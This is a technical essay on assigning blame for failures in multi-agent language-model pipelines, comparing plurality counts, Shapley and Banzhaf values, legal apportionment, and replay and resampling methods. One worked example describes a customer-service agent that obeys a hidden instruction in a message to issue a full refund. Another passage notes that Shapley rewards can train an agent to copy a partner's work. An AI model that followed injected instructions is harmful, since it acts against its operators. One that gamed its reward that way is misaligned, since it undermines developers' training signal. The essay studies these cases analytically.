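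Missing combinations are more troublesome, because the proof needs both members of every pair. Suppose the engineer of the briefing pipeline has run only {R}, {R,W}, {C,R} and {C,R,W}. The last two fail, so C and R both have a membership count of 2. C's count reflects its effect, since adding C to {R} and {R,W} made both fail. R has the same count only because the engineer never replaced it, and the four runs contain no evidence about whether R matters.

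A partial table can be enough if the engineer chooses the runs well. In the full run and the three runs with one substitute each, {C,R,W}, {C,R} and {C,W} fail and {R,W} passes. C is therefore in three failing combinations, and R and W are in two each. Among the untested runs, only {R} could add to R's count and only {W} could add to W's, so each could tie with C but not overtake it. If the engineer also knows that restoring an original component never makes a failing run pass, then {R} and {W} must pass because {R,W} does. C alone then has the highest count, which the engineer can establish with four runs instead of eight.

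Unequal numbers of runs distort the counts in a similar way. Suppose the engineer tests {C,R} 20 times, {C,W} 5 times and {C,R,W} 10 times, and every run fails. R then appears in 30 failed runs and W in 15, although they have identical roles in the table. Using one failure rate per combination removes the imbalance. The pairing argument still works with rates. The sum of the rates for combinations with a component, minus the sum for those without it, equals the sum of the changes in failure rate from adding the component to each combination that lacks it.

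## When does the Shapley value blame a different component?

A Banzhaf count gives every swing equal weight. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, also adds up swings but gives more weight to those in very small and very large combinations. This weighting changes the components' shares more often than their ranking. In a pass/fail table where restoring an original component never repairs a run, plurality and the Shapley value can rank two components in opposite orders only if the table has at least seven components. When failures are graded, this can happen with three.

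### The average over all orders

To calculate the Shapley value for the briefing pipeline, an engineer can start with all three substitutes and replace them with the original components one at a time. The component whose replacement makes the run start failing gets the blame for that order of switching.

| Order of switching | First failing combination | Component that takes the blame |
|---|---|---|
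| C, R, W | {C,R} | R |
| C, W, R | {C,W} | W |
| R, C, W | {C,R} | C |
| W, C, R | {C,W} | C |
| R, W, C | {C,R,W} | C |
| W, R, C | {C,R,W} | C |

C takes the blame in four of the six orders, and R and W in one each. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for C and 1/6 each for R and W.

In general, let v(S) be the outcome with combination S: 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, or a degree of severity. The Shapley value of component i is the sum, over all combinations S without i, of

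s!(n − s − 1)!/n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where n is the number of components and s is the number in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the components in S come before i. With many components there are too many orders to try, so engineers estimate the average from a sample.

With seven components, the weights are as follows.

| Components already switched (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
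|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of such combinations | 1 | 6 | 15 | 20 | 15 | 6 | 1 |
| Weight of each, in 420ths | 60 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 60 |

Each size has the same total weight, 60/420, but there are more combinations of the middle sizes, so each of those gets less. A swing in which a component makes the run fail by itself counts 20 times as much as a swing in a combination of three others. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) applies both measures to technical systems and contrasts these weights with the Banzhaf weight, which is the same for every size (here 1/64).

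The engineer can install the original versions in any order, even though R always acts before W and C when the system runs. The engineer can also start from the failed run and replace one component at a time until the run passes. This gives the same shares, because reversing an order leaves the change of outcome at the same component.

The "either" and "both" cases of two faulty components have the same Shapley values. In the "either" case the first switch makes the run fail, and in the "both" case the second one does. Each component comes first in one order and second in the other, so each gets 1/2. The shares add up to the whole failure, unlike leave-one-out effects. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends replacing leave-one-out effects with Shapley values when dividing credit among several people for a good outcome. But the equal shares don't show how many components need replacing,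 which is one in the "both" case and two in the "either" case.

### Which conditions lead to this formula?

Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total effect of switching every component from reference to original.
- Symmetry: interchangeable components get equal shares.
- Null player: an irrelevant component gets nothing.
- Additivity: if two failure tables are added together, row by row, the shares add up too.

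The last axiom, additivity, makes little sense for passes and failures. If a run fails in both tables, the sum has a 2 in that row, which is neither a pass nor a failure. *An Axiomatization of the Shapley-Shubik Index for Interval Decisions* (2019) explains the usual remedy of replacing additivity with an axiom called transfer. From any two tables, we can build a third that shows a failure wherever at least one of them does and a fourth that shows a failure only where both do. Transfer requires each component's shares in the third and fourth tables to have the same sum as its shares in the first two. Together with the other three axioms, transfer again leaves only the Shapley value.

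The axioms alone determine the pipeline's Shapley values, so we don't need to average over orders. The pipeline fails if C and R are both original, or if C and W are both original.

| Table | C | R | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails when C and R are original | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Fails when C and W are original | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Fails only when all three are original | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The pipeline: first row + second row − third row | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

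Efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom determine the first three rows, and transfer gives the fourth.

The Shapley value and the Banzhaf count are both semivalues, which average a component's effects with weights that depend only on the size of the combination. *On ordinal equivalence of the Shapley and Banzhaf values for cooperative games* (Freixas, 2009) notes that the Shapley value is the only semivalue that is efficient, meaning that its shares always sum to the total.

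### When must the rankings agree?

To compare two components i and j, take any group S of the other components and add i to it in one run and j in another. Let D(S) be the outcome with i minus the outcome with j. In a pass/fail table, D(S) is 1 if the run fails only with i, −1 if it fails only with j, and 0 otherwise.

Combinations that contain both components or neither have no effect on the comparison of their membership counts. The difference between the counts is therefore the sum of D(S) over all groups. The difference between the Shapley values is the sum of the same terms, each divided by

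(n − 1) × (the number of groups of that size).

If replacing j with i in any failing combination that contains j but not i still gives a failing run, then D(S) is never negative, so neither difference can be negative. If D(S) is also positive for at least one group, both differences are positive. Plurality and the Shapley value therefore agree on how to rank i and j. Game theorists call this relation desirability. In the pipeline, C is more desirable than W because no failing combination contains W without C, while {C,R} fails and {R,W} passes.

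If one component in every pair can replace the other in this way, the two rankings agree completely. This condition holds whenever each mistake adds a fixed amount of harm and the run fails when the total exceeds a threshold, because a more harmful mistake can replace a less harmful one. Tomiyama proved in 1987 that the rankings agree for voting systems of this kind. According to *On ordinal equivalence of power measures given by regular semivalues*, Diffo Lambo and Moulen extended the result in 2002 to all systems where every pair is comparable in this way. The paper then relaxes the condition further, requiring only that, of any two components, one has at least as many swings as the other at every size of combination.

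*Ordinal equivalence of power indices* (Freixas, 2011) gives an example that needs the weaker condition. The minimal failing combinations are {1,2,3} and {1,4,5}. Component 2 cannot replace component 4 in {1,4,5}, and 4 cannot replace 2 in {1,2,3}. But each has one swing in a combination of three components and two in combinations of four, so both rules rank them equally.

### Why a reversal needs seven components

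The same comparison shows that small pass/fail tables cannot produce a reversal if restoring an original component never repairs a run. Suppose neither i nor j can always replace the other. Then neither makes the run fail on its own, because a component that did could replace any other. The run must also fail when every component except i is present, and when every component except j is present. Otherwise, one of the two would belong to no failing combination without the other. So D(S) is 0 for the empty group and for the group of all the others.

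With three components, there are no other groups. With four, the only other groups are groups of one. With five, there are three groups of one and three groups of two, so all six have the same weight. In each case, the two differences have the same sign or are both zero.

Freixas and Pons (2008), in *Hierarchies achievable in simple games*, had confirmed this by exhaustive checking. Counting tables that differ only in the voters' names as one, there are 8 such tables for three voters, 28 for four and 202 for five. The rankings agree in all of them, including 17 five-voter tables that fail even the weaker condition about swings of each size.

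With six components, there are four besides i and j, which form four groups of one, six pairs and four groups of three. Let u be the sum of D(S) over the groups of one and three, and w the sum over the pairs. The difference in membership counts is u + w, and the difference in Shapley values is (3u + 2w)/60. For the Shapley value to favour i while the count favours j, w must lie strictly between −3u/2 and −u. Since u and w are whole numbers, u must be at least 3 and w at most −4.

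So j makes the run fail with at least four of the six pairs, and i with at most two. Then i cannot make the run fail with any single component, because it would also do so with the three pairs that include that component. And j makes the run fail with every group of three, because each such group contains three pairs and at most two pairs are harmless with j. So D(S) is never positive for groups of one or three, which means u cannot be 3 and a reversal is impossible.

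With six components, though, two that belong to the same number of failing combinations can have different Shapley values. Suppose a run fails if A is original and so is either P or all of X, Y and Z. Suppose it also fails if B is original together with at least one of P and X and at least one of Y and Z, and that it succeeds otherwise. A and B then belong to 20 failing combinations each, but A's Shapley value is higher by 1/60.

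If mistakes can mask each other, a full reversal needs only five components. For example, suppose i ruins the result alone but not together with just x or just y, while j ruins it with just x or just y but not alone, and i and j are otherwise interchangeable. The count favours j by 2 to 1, but the Shapley value favours i because it gives the empty group three times the weight of a group of one.

### A case with seven components

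Suppose a team writes a report for a client and a short version for a website. Components P and Q make one serious error each, and X, Y and Z make one minor error each. A checks the report, which is unacceptable if it contains a serious error or all three minor ones. B checks the website version, which is unacceptable if it contains any two errors. The original A and B let every error through, and their substitutes catch them all. The run fails if either document is unacceptable.

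The run fails if A is original along with P, Q, or all three of X, Y and Z. It also fails if B is original along with at least two of P, Q, X, Y and Z. There are 79 failing combinations.

| Component | Membership count | Swings | Shapley value, in 420ths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 53 | 27 | 116 |
| B | 54 | 29 | 109 |
| P, Q (each) | 47 | 15 | 60 |
| X, Y, Z (each) | 43 | 7 | 25 |

Plurality picks B, and the Shapley value picks A. Leave-one-out identifies no component, because replacing either checker still leaves the other to let through a bad document, and removing one error does not prevent either version from failing.

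The two checkers differ in only five of the 32 groups that the other components can form. With P alone or Q alone, the run fails under A but not under B. With exactly two of X, Y and Z, it fails under B but not under A. B therefore has the higher count, 3 to 2. But the Shapley value gives each group of one a weight of 1/30 and each pair a weight of 1/60, because there are five groups of one and ten pairs. A's Shapley value is therefore higher by 2/30 − 3/60 = 1/60, the difference between 116/420 and 109/420.

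Freixas describes an interpretation by Guillermo Owen that helps in choosing between these answers. Suppose each component is in its original version with probability p, independently of the rest. The Banzhaf value is the chance that a component is pivotal when p is 1/2, and the Shapley value is that chance averaged over all values of p from 0 to 1. In this example, A's chance minus B's is

p(1 − p)³(2 − 5p).

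A is more likely to be pivotal if p is below 0.4, and B is more likely to be if p is above 0.4. When components seldom make mistakes, serious errors on their own are more common than pairs of minor ones, so an engineer who wants to prevent future failures has a reason to start with A. Estimating p would be better still, since neither measure is based on how often these components actually err.

### How common are reversals?

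*Discrepancies among TU Games Solutions* (Merlin, Valognes and Pai, 2004) discusses a 1971 proposal for amending Canada's constitution in which swing counts and Shapley values rank two groups of provinces in opposite orders. An amendment needed Ontario, Quebec, at least two of the four Atlantic provinces, and either British Columbia and at least one prairie province or all three prairie provinces. Ontario and Quebec always had to agree, so the calculation here covers only the other eight provinces. Each Atlantic province has 24 swings and a Shapley value of 78/840, while each prairie province has 22 swings and a Shapley value of 88/840. (One of the paper's tables swaps the labels of these two groups.) The prairie provinces have the higher Shapley value because more of their swings are in coalitions of six or seven, where the Shapley weights are larger.

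Merlin and colleagues then simulated voting systems in which a proposal must pass two weighted votes, each with random weights. When both thresholds were half the total weight, the two indices' rankings contradicted each other on at least one pair of voters in 4.5 per cent of systems with seven voters, 18.3 per cent with eight and 56.0 per cent with eleven. Freixas, however, looked at actual voting systems and concluded that the two indices are "almost indistinguishable" as rankings.

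The difference comes mostly from the systems they considered. In the simulations, a voter's weight in one vote was unrelated to its weight in the other, and Merlin and colleagues suggest that this could explain the high rates. Most real voting systems have a more consistent order of strength, as does a pipeline that fails when total harm passes one limit. The team with two documents has no such order, because an error that ruins the report by itself counts no more on the website than a minor error does. Reversals are more likely in teams like that, although many of the simulated reversals may have involved components that neither rule would rank first.

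### Graded failures

Plurality and the Shapley value can disagree for a different reason when failures are graded by severity. Suppose component 1 deletes 90 of a customer's 100 files. Component 2 orders the deletion of all 100, and component 3, which approves deletions, lets the order through. Severity is the share of files lost.

| Original components | Severity |
|---|---|
| {1}, {1,2}, {1,3} | 0.9 |
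| {2,3}, {1,2,3} | 1 |
| none, {2}, {3} | 0 |

Component 1 adds 0.9 in the four orders where it comes first or second, and nothing in the two where it comes last. Its Shapley value is 4 × 0.9/6 = 0.6, and components 2 and 3 get 0.2 each. Plurality picks components 2 and 3, because each is in both combinations in the worst class and component 1 is in only one. Leave-one-out also picks components 2 and 3, because replacing either saves ten files, while replacing component 1 saves none.

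If a severity of 0.9 or more counts as failure, five combinations fail. Component 1 belongs to four of them and the others to three each, so the plurality count now picks component 1 instead. Leave-one-out identifies no component at this threshold.

The Shapley weights are not the cause of this disagreement. Merlin and colleagues point out that with three components the Shapley and Banzhaf values always give the same ranking, even for graded outcomes. Plurality differs because it uses only the worst class, so the last ten files decide the answer and the first 90 have no effect. The Shapley value instead averages the two possible boundaries:

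- If 0.9 or more counts as failure, the shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.
- If only 1 counts as failure, they are 0, 1/2 and 1/2.

By additivity, the first boundary has a weight of 0.9 and the second a weight of 0.1, so the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Component 1 keeps the largest share as long as it deletes more than half of the files, so a small error in measuring the damage would not change the answer here.

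That stability depends on the severities being meaningful quantities, not just a ranking. With more components, the Shapley and Banzhaf values can also disagree. Merlin and colleagues modelled games in which coalitions of the same size differ only by random noise. The two values ranked a given pair of players differently in 10 per cent of cases with four players and 43 per cent with twelve. They think real cases would probably show less disagreement, because only noise separates the players in their model.

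### Dividing a bill for damages

When several parties have to pay for one loss, their shares must add up to the total. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, apply the Shapley value to this problem in tort law, the law of compensation for harm. They estimate the damage each group of wrongdoers would have caused without the others, which gives a graded failure table in dollars.

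When harms occur in sequence, with each wrongdoer adding to the damage and none of it possible without the first, the Shapley value divides each new piece of damage equally among everyone who has acted so far. Suppose three agents handle an order one after another. The first makes an error that costs $6,000, and each later agent adds another $6,000 to the damage. The first agent's share is $6,000 + $3,000 + $2,000 = $11,000, the second's is $5,000 and the third's is $2,000.

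Ferey and Dehez prove that, for such sequences, only this rule satisfies efficiency and two further conditions. The first is that nobody's share depends on damage that happened before they acted. The second is that someone who adds no immediate damage pays the same as the next person in the sequence. With three agents, for example, the proof starts with the third and works backwards. If only the third agent adds damage, the second condition makes each agent pay a third of it, and the first condition fixes the third agent's share at that amount whatever happened earlier. The same reasoning then fixes the second agent's share, and the first agent pays the rest.

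A court may divide responsibility unequally. In *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001), an employee fell because the bank had neglected its forecourt, and a hospital trust then negligently advised an amputation. The English Court of Appeal valued the harm from the fall at £53,945 and the further harm from the amputation at £112,008. It held the bank responsible for all of the first amount and 25 per cent of the second.

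| Method | Bank | Hospital trust | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | £165,953 | £112,008 | £277,961 |
| Shapley value | £109,949 | £56,004 | £165,953 |
| The court's division | £81,947 | £84,006 | £165,953 |

A plurality count would select both parties and give no amounts. Ferey and Dehez show that the court's division is a weighted Shapley value, with weights of 0.25 and 0.75 instead of equal weights. They find the same two steps in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, which first divides the damage by cause and then divides each part by degree of responsibility.

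The weights answer an objection to symmetry. Ferey and Dehez quote the economist Peyton Young, who considers symmetry implausible when the parties differ in some relevant way that the table does not include. The bank and the trust have equal effects on the second part of the harm, but the court thought the trust much more at fault. The weights can reflect that difference in fault, though they have to come from a judgment about conduct. In a sequence like this one, every weighted Shapley value still makes each group pay at least the damage it would have caused alone and at most the damage its absence would have prevented, so the bank can never pay less than £53,945.

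A second objection concerns incentives. Economists of law often ask which payments would lead people to take the right amount of care. With two parties, these may be the leave-one-out effects, because each party then faces the whole loss that it could have prevented. In *Webb*, those payments together exceed the loss by £112,008. Ferey and Dehez reply that it would be unfair to charge people more in total than the loss they caused together. They suggest choosing the acceptable division with the best incentives, and accept that this compromise may not minimise the total cost of accidents.

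In a separate article, *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez extend the approach to harms with more than one sufficient cause. The shares are useful in these cases because nobody would be liable under the leave-one-out test, which lawyers call the but-for test.

### Dividing a reward among models

Developers who train a team of language models face a similar problem when assigning credit for success. They usually have one score for the whole team but need a separate reward for each model. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes using each agent's Shapley value as its reward.

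The team's score is between 0 and 1. To find the score of a smaller group, the developers replay the original run up to the first turn of an agent outside the group. From there, the group's agents produce new messages, and a fixed baseline replaces the other agents. The Shapley values then divide the score among the agents, and a judge model labels each message to divide an agent's reward further. An agent that lowers the team's score on average gets a negative reward.

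Yang and colleagues use Shapley-based credit only for successful runs. In a failed run the score is 0, so the shares would have to sum to 0 and would help little in identifying which agent went wrong. For failures, they locate the first error and reward later attempts to repair it. Their proposal is theoretical and includes no experiments, though they mention SHARP, a 2026 system that also uses Shapley-based credit for teams.

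Shapley values can reward an agent for duplicating another's work, contrary to the expectation that they discourage redundancy. If two agents can each complete the task alone, they are in the same position as the two components in the "either" case, and each gets 1/2. An agent that learns to copy its partner's work therefore takes half of the partner's reward without improving the team's score. Leave-one-out rewards would give both agents nothing, so training would not reinforce either agent's work. Developers who want less duplication need a separate penalty for it.

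### Are the axioms right for blame?

Efficiency makes sense for dividing a bill or a reward, because the total is fixed, but it is harder to justify for a diagnosis. Freixas distinguishes power as a payoff, which the Shapley value suits, from power as influence, which people usually measure with Banzhaf counts. An engineer deciding which component to inspect first needs only a ranking, and has no reason to require that one component's score fall when another's rises.

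The null player axiom guarantees that an irrelevant component gets 0, but a component that gets 0 may still be faulty. In the earlier example of masking, R and E each overstate a cost by $5 million and W understates it by the same amount. The Shapley values are 1/2 for R, 1/2 for E and 0 for W. W makes the figure wrong when it is the only original component, but it offsets another component's error in equally many orders, so its contributions sum to 0.

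Symmetry applies to components, so the shares depend on what counts as one component. Suppose the engineer of the briefing pipeline treats the checker as two components, its model and its instructions, and the checker misses errors only if both are original. The model and the instructions then get 5/12 each, and R and W get 1/12 each. The checker's combined share rises from 2/3 to 5/6, although the pipeline itself is unchanged. Plurality still selects both parts of the checker, since both belong to every failing combination. Anyone who uses the shares to divide costs should settle the list of components beforehand, ideally so that a single team can repair each one.

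## How is one component changed while the rest of the run is kept?

To fill in a row of the failure table, an engineer has to rerun the job with some components changed and the others kept. Keeping a component could mean reusing its original output or running it again on the new input. Suppose the engineer of the briefing pipeline replaces only the researcher R, and the new R copies the cost figure correctly. If the engineer reuses W's original draft, it still contains the wrong figure, so no change to R can affect the result. If W writes a new draft from the corrected figures, W may also get the merger date right this time. The briefing would then pass, and the engineer would blame R for both mistakes.

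Mill's method of difference requires two runs that differ in only one circumstance. When agents read each other's messages, the runs can be matched only up to the change, because later differences are its effects. Engineers therefore usually keep everything before the changed step and let the later components respond to the change.

*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how quickly the recorded remainder of a run becomes useless. Two language models of different sizes worked as software repair agents. At 30 or 70 per cent of the way through a run, Gonuguntla rebuilt the state by rerunning the recorded commands and let the other model continue. The next action differed from the recorded one after 74 to 77 per cent of the early switches. When the same model continued, it differed in 35 per cent of cases for the smaller model and 6 per cent for the larger.

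Combining logs from separate runs did not work either. Gonuguntla tried to predict the result of each switch from the new model's own log on the same task. The predictions missed all three switches that succeeded and included two successes that never happened. Each model solved at most 3 per cent of the tasks on its own, so there were few successes to predict.

### Five ways to change an agent

| Change | What replaces the agent's action | Question it answers |
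|---|---|---|
| Delete it | An empty message | What difference did it make to have this agent? |
| Silence it | A fixed placeholder with no content | The same, but later agents can see that it had a turn |
| Swap the model | The action of a different model | Would another model have done better in this role? |
| Resample | A new action by the same agent in the same situation | Would the agent usually have done this? |
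| Correct it | An action written to be right | Could the run still have succeeded from this point? |

Each change compares the component with a different reference version, so the verdict on the same run can differ. The checker C let two errors through. It may have missed them by chance, its model may be too weak to notice such errors, or it may have had no access to the source documents.

| Change to C | Chance slip | Weak model | No documents |
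|---|---|---|---|
| Delete C and send the draft unchecked | fail | fail | fail |
| Resample C | usually pass | fail | fail |
| Swap in a stronger model | pass | pass | fail |
| Insert a corrected briefing | pass | pass | pass |

Deleting C clears it of blame in every column, because a checker that misses an error has the same effect as no checker. Inserting a correction implicates C in every column. Resampling and swapping the model are more useful for deciding on a repair, because together they distinguish the three explanations.

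### Deleting an agent whose messages others read

Deletion is convenient because it needs no substitute. But if the engineer deletes R, W receives a request for a briefing without the figures for it. W may invent some or refuse to write. Either way, the run fails at least as badly as before, so the test doesn't show that R made a mistake.

*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves a general lower bound on how much deleting an agent's message changes the prompts received by a later agent, when those prompts include the message word for word. It measures the change by total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two situations give to any one event. The probability that the message in the prompt is not empty is 0 after a deletion and 1 − p otherwise, where p is the chance that the agent would have written an empty message anyway.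 The distance is therefore at least 1 − p. Working agents almost never write empty messages, so this is close to 1, the maximum. After a deletion, the later agent is responding to a kind of prompt that it would hardly ever receive in normal use.

This shift matters only if it affects the result. Let V be the expected score of the run, given what the later agent has read. The bias from deletion is at most

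(highest V − lowest V) × total variation distance.

If the later agent ignores the message, V is the same whatever the message says, and the bias is zero. More reruns will not reduce a nonzero bias, because deletion measures the value of having the agent there, not the value of what it wrote compared with what it might have written. The bias is the same for every message the agent could have written at that point, so it doesn't affect a ranking of those messages. But it differs between agents, so it can distort the ranking of agents that an engineer needs for attribution.

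Chen, Sun and colleagues also measured the bias in a team that solves mathematics problems. A reasoner writes a plan, an actor works out a solution and a verifier gives the final answer. For 150 problems, they deleted the plan and compared the success rate with the average for plans that the reasoner normally writes. In 52 cases, the plan strongly influenced the final answer and different plans had different success rates. In these cases, the average absolute change in success rate after deletion was 0.20, but the average signed change was only 0.02 because increases and decreases nearly cancelled out. Part of the 0.20 must be sampling noise, since two noisy estimates differ even when the true rates are equal. Using a placeholder instead of an empty message made no detectable difference.

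Chen, Sun and colleagues recommend resampling instead. Their method keeps the history up to a message, samples several alternatives to that message from the same agent, continues the run from each one to the end and compares the average scores. Later agents read only messages that the agent could have sent.

### Resampling one step also redraws the later ones

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses resampling to find the step that caused a failure. It treats a run as a causal model, much like those of Halpern and Pearl but with chance included. At each step, the agent's state consists of its instructions, its tool descriptions and all the messages so far. The agent draws an action at random, with probabilities that depend on the state, and a tool returns a result, which becomes part of the next state. At the end, a function chosen by the user scores the outcome.

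An intervention changes one part of this model and lets the agent make all later decisions again. The software can redraw the action, force a particular action, replace the tool's result, edit the message history, or switch to another model from a given step on. To attribute a failure, it keeps the actions before a step, redraws the action at that step, and runs forward many times. It reports the step's effect as the drop in the share of bad outcomes compared with the observed run, with a confidence interval.

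In Shah's main example, a customer-service agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Suppose the agent would decide on a refund 40 per cent of the time, and the other steps don't affect whether one is issued.

| Step redrawn | Reruns that end in a refund | Effect |
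|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 40% | 0.6 |
| Decide to refund | 40% | 0.6 |
| Issue the refund | 100% | 0 |
| Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

The lookup seems to matter as much as the decision because redrawing the lookup also redraws the decision. Any irrelevant step before the decision would have the same effect, so the size of an effect cannot identify the cause. Shah solves this with the point-of-commitment rule, which picks the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In this example, that step is the decision to refund, the last point at which a new decision could still have rescued the run.

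Which step the rule picks can depend on the number of reruns. Suppose the agent would reconsider 5 per cent of the time when issuing the refund. With 20 reruns, this effect is usually too small to distinguish from zero, and the rule picks the decision. With several hundred, the interval excludes zero and the rule picks the step that issues the refund, although the decision matters far more. An engineer could avoid this by ignoring effects below some minimum size.

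### Two steps that fail together

A rule that picks one step also has trouble when a failure needs two. Shah tested this on an artificial model with three steps, in which the outcome is bad only if two specific steps both go wrong. The method treats each step as a component, with the recorded action as the original version and a redraw as the reference version. A redrawn step goes wrong with probability q = 0.3, so the total effect to explain is 1 − q² = 0.91.

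| Steps kept as recorded | Chance of a bad outcome |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| First only | 0.3 |
| Second only | 0.3 |
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |

If we keep the second step and redraw the first, the chance of a bad outcome falls from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. Redrawing only the second step also has an effect of 0.7. The two effects add up to 1.4, but redrawing both steps lowers the chance by only 0.91. The excess of 0.49 is the chance that both redraws go right (0.7 × 0.7). In those cases either redraw alone would have prevented the bad outcome, so adding the two effects counts them twice.

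The Shapley value averages over the two orders. Each step's value is

½ × (0.3 − 0.09) + ½ × (1 − 0.3) = 0.455,

and the two values sum to 0.91. Shah estimated them from random orders and got 0.44 and 0.45, with a value near zero for the irrelevant third step and a total of 0.909. The total is below 1 because the reference versions also fail together 9 per cent of the time.

Each step's effect is 0.7 if the other step stays as recorded. But when the software redraws the first step, it also redraws the second, so the chance of a bad outcome falls to 0.09 and the first step's effect is 0.91. The second step's effect is still 0.7. The point-of-commitment rule then picks only the second step, although both steps have identical roles in the failure. The rule correctly identifies the last chance to prevent the failure, but the second step is not the only cause.

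Shah validated the method only on artificial models of this kind. They are a sensible first check because the right answer is known, and they show that the calculations work, but they are not evidence that the method works on language-model agents, whose later decisions depend on earlier ones in complicated ways. Shah also does not cover tools with real side effects.

### Inserting a correction

Resampling cannot repair a mistake that an agent makes every time, so someone has to write a better action. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates this for teams in which an orchestrator instructs other agents. A language model reads the log, suggests where the run went wrong, and edits the plan or an instruction at that point. The software tries each edit three times, each time restoring a saved checkpoint, inserting the edit and resuming the run. The message logs in existing datasets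 did not contain enough information to resume a run, so Ma and colleagues collected new failures with checkpoints.

Ma and colleagues count a suggestion as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed. They count it as refuted only if the agents carried out the edit in at least two reruns and still made little progress. This requirement matters because agents often do not follow the edit. Of 99 edits on one set of web research tasks, 16 validated the suggestion, 5 partly validated it, 21 refuted it and 57 were inconclusive. In one inconclusive case, the edit told a browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that. After they added the tool and improved the handling of PDF files, edits could repair this case and two others.

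Two successes out of three can also be luck. If a rerun without any edit would succeed 30 per cent of the time, a useless edit would pass the test 22 per cent of the time. The ReplayRCA benchmark of Canale and Soulis allows for this by comparing each repair with reruns in which the agent repeats its own action.

Ma and colleagues also found that several edits could each repair the same failure. We would expect this in the "both" case, where correcting either of two mistakes prevents the failure. A successful correction therefore identifies one place to repair the run, but there may be others, so the engineer still has to test the other steps.

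*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests every step of a failed run. A language model proposes three small corrections to each step, and the step counts as responsible if any of them turns the failure into a success. This repaired 555 of 1,299 failures on four benchmarks. A fourth proposal could add steps to the list of responsible ones but never remove any, so the list depends partly on how many corrections the model proposes. More seriously, the software re-executed the corrected runs only on the coding benchmark. On the other three, which account for 354 of the 555 repairs, a model predicted the outcome, so those repairs are weaker evidence.

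### Does the restored run match the original?

All these methods assume that the software can return a run to an earlier point. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this assumption in a simulated environment where tool calls fail at random. A fixed script chose the actions, so a language model could not cause any differences. They saved the environment at 24 points, restored five copies of each and compared how the runs continued.

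The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 cases, but they differed from the live run in 9 cases when tools failed 5 per cent of the time and in 20 cases when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The random failures came from a fixed sequence of numbers, and the saved state did not include the position in that sequence. Each copy therefore started from the beginning, whereas the live run had already used some of the numbers. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored the position, every copy matched the live run.

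Comparing the copies with each other would not have revealed the problem. Checking the final result would not have either, because the script retried failed calls until they worked, so the final grade was the same in every run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore recommend comparing an unedited restored run with the live one and reporting how often they match. They found no such measurement in the replay methods they reviewed, which include DoVer and Causal Agent Replay.

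The copies differed from the live run about as often as two independent random sequences would, so each copy was in effect a new draw. A new draw can help estimate a failure rate, but it can't show whether this particular run would have passed. The copies also agreed with each other, which is a problem when estimating a rate. If 20 reruns all use the same random numbers and nothing else varies, they amount to one observation.

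A language model adds further variation, even if the software restores its text exactly. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) studied points in mathematics solutions where a model was nearly undecided between two tokens. It estimated which token was more likely to lead to the right answer, then repeated the estimate. Two identical passes from the model's stored internal state disagreed on 9 to 23 per cent of the estimates. When the model had to read the text again, the disagreement rate was 14 to 28 percentage points higher. The differences came from rounding, which varies with the order in which the hardware adds numbers. That order depends on how the hardware groups its work, and a tiny difference can change a close decision. When the software kept the order fixed, all the passes were identical. The errors had no clear direction, so averages over many estimates were mostly reliable,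 but lists of "critical" tokens changed.

This variation remains even when a model is set to always choose the most likely next token. Gonuguntla used that setting, and the smaller model still departed from its own recorded run in more than 90 per cent of the control reruns, while the larger one did so in about half. Without these controls, much of this variation would have looked like an effect of switching models. The controls serve the same purpose as replacing the checker in the briefing pipeline with an identical copy.

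Some things cannot be restored. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) gives irreversible operations and changing external services as examples. If R had emailed a client to ask for the cost figure, a rerun that worded the question differently could not produce the client's answer to the new wording. Chen, Sun and colleagues offer a guarantee only if everything that can affect the rest of a run is either in the record, so that the software can restore it, or genuinely random, so that the software can draw it again.

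### The cost of a full table

Because outcomes vary, the engineer has to run each combination several times. Seven components have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so running each one 20 times takes 2,560 runs. Leave-one-out needs only the full system and seven versions with one substitute each, which takes 8 × 20 = 160 runs.

Scoring every combination of agents or modules is feasible when there are only a few. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a test with three agents on 50 cases from a health benchmark, where scoring every non-empty combination required seven scores per case. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) divides an agent into four modules (planning, reasoning, action and reflection), which have 16 possible combinations.

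Comparing 2,560 runs with 160 overstates the disadvantage of the full table. Every run in the full table helps estimate every component's effect, because half of all combinations contain any given component. A leave-one-out test provides only 40 runs for each component, 20 with it and 20 without. From the full table, the engineer can calculate a component's Banzhaf value, which is the average failure rate of the combinations with the component minus that of the combinations without it.

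| Design for seven components | Runs | Largest possible standard error of each effect |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, 20 runs per combination | 160 | 0.16 |
| Full table, one run per combination | 128 | 0.09 |
| Full table, 20 runs per combination | 2,560 | 0.02 |

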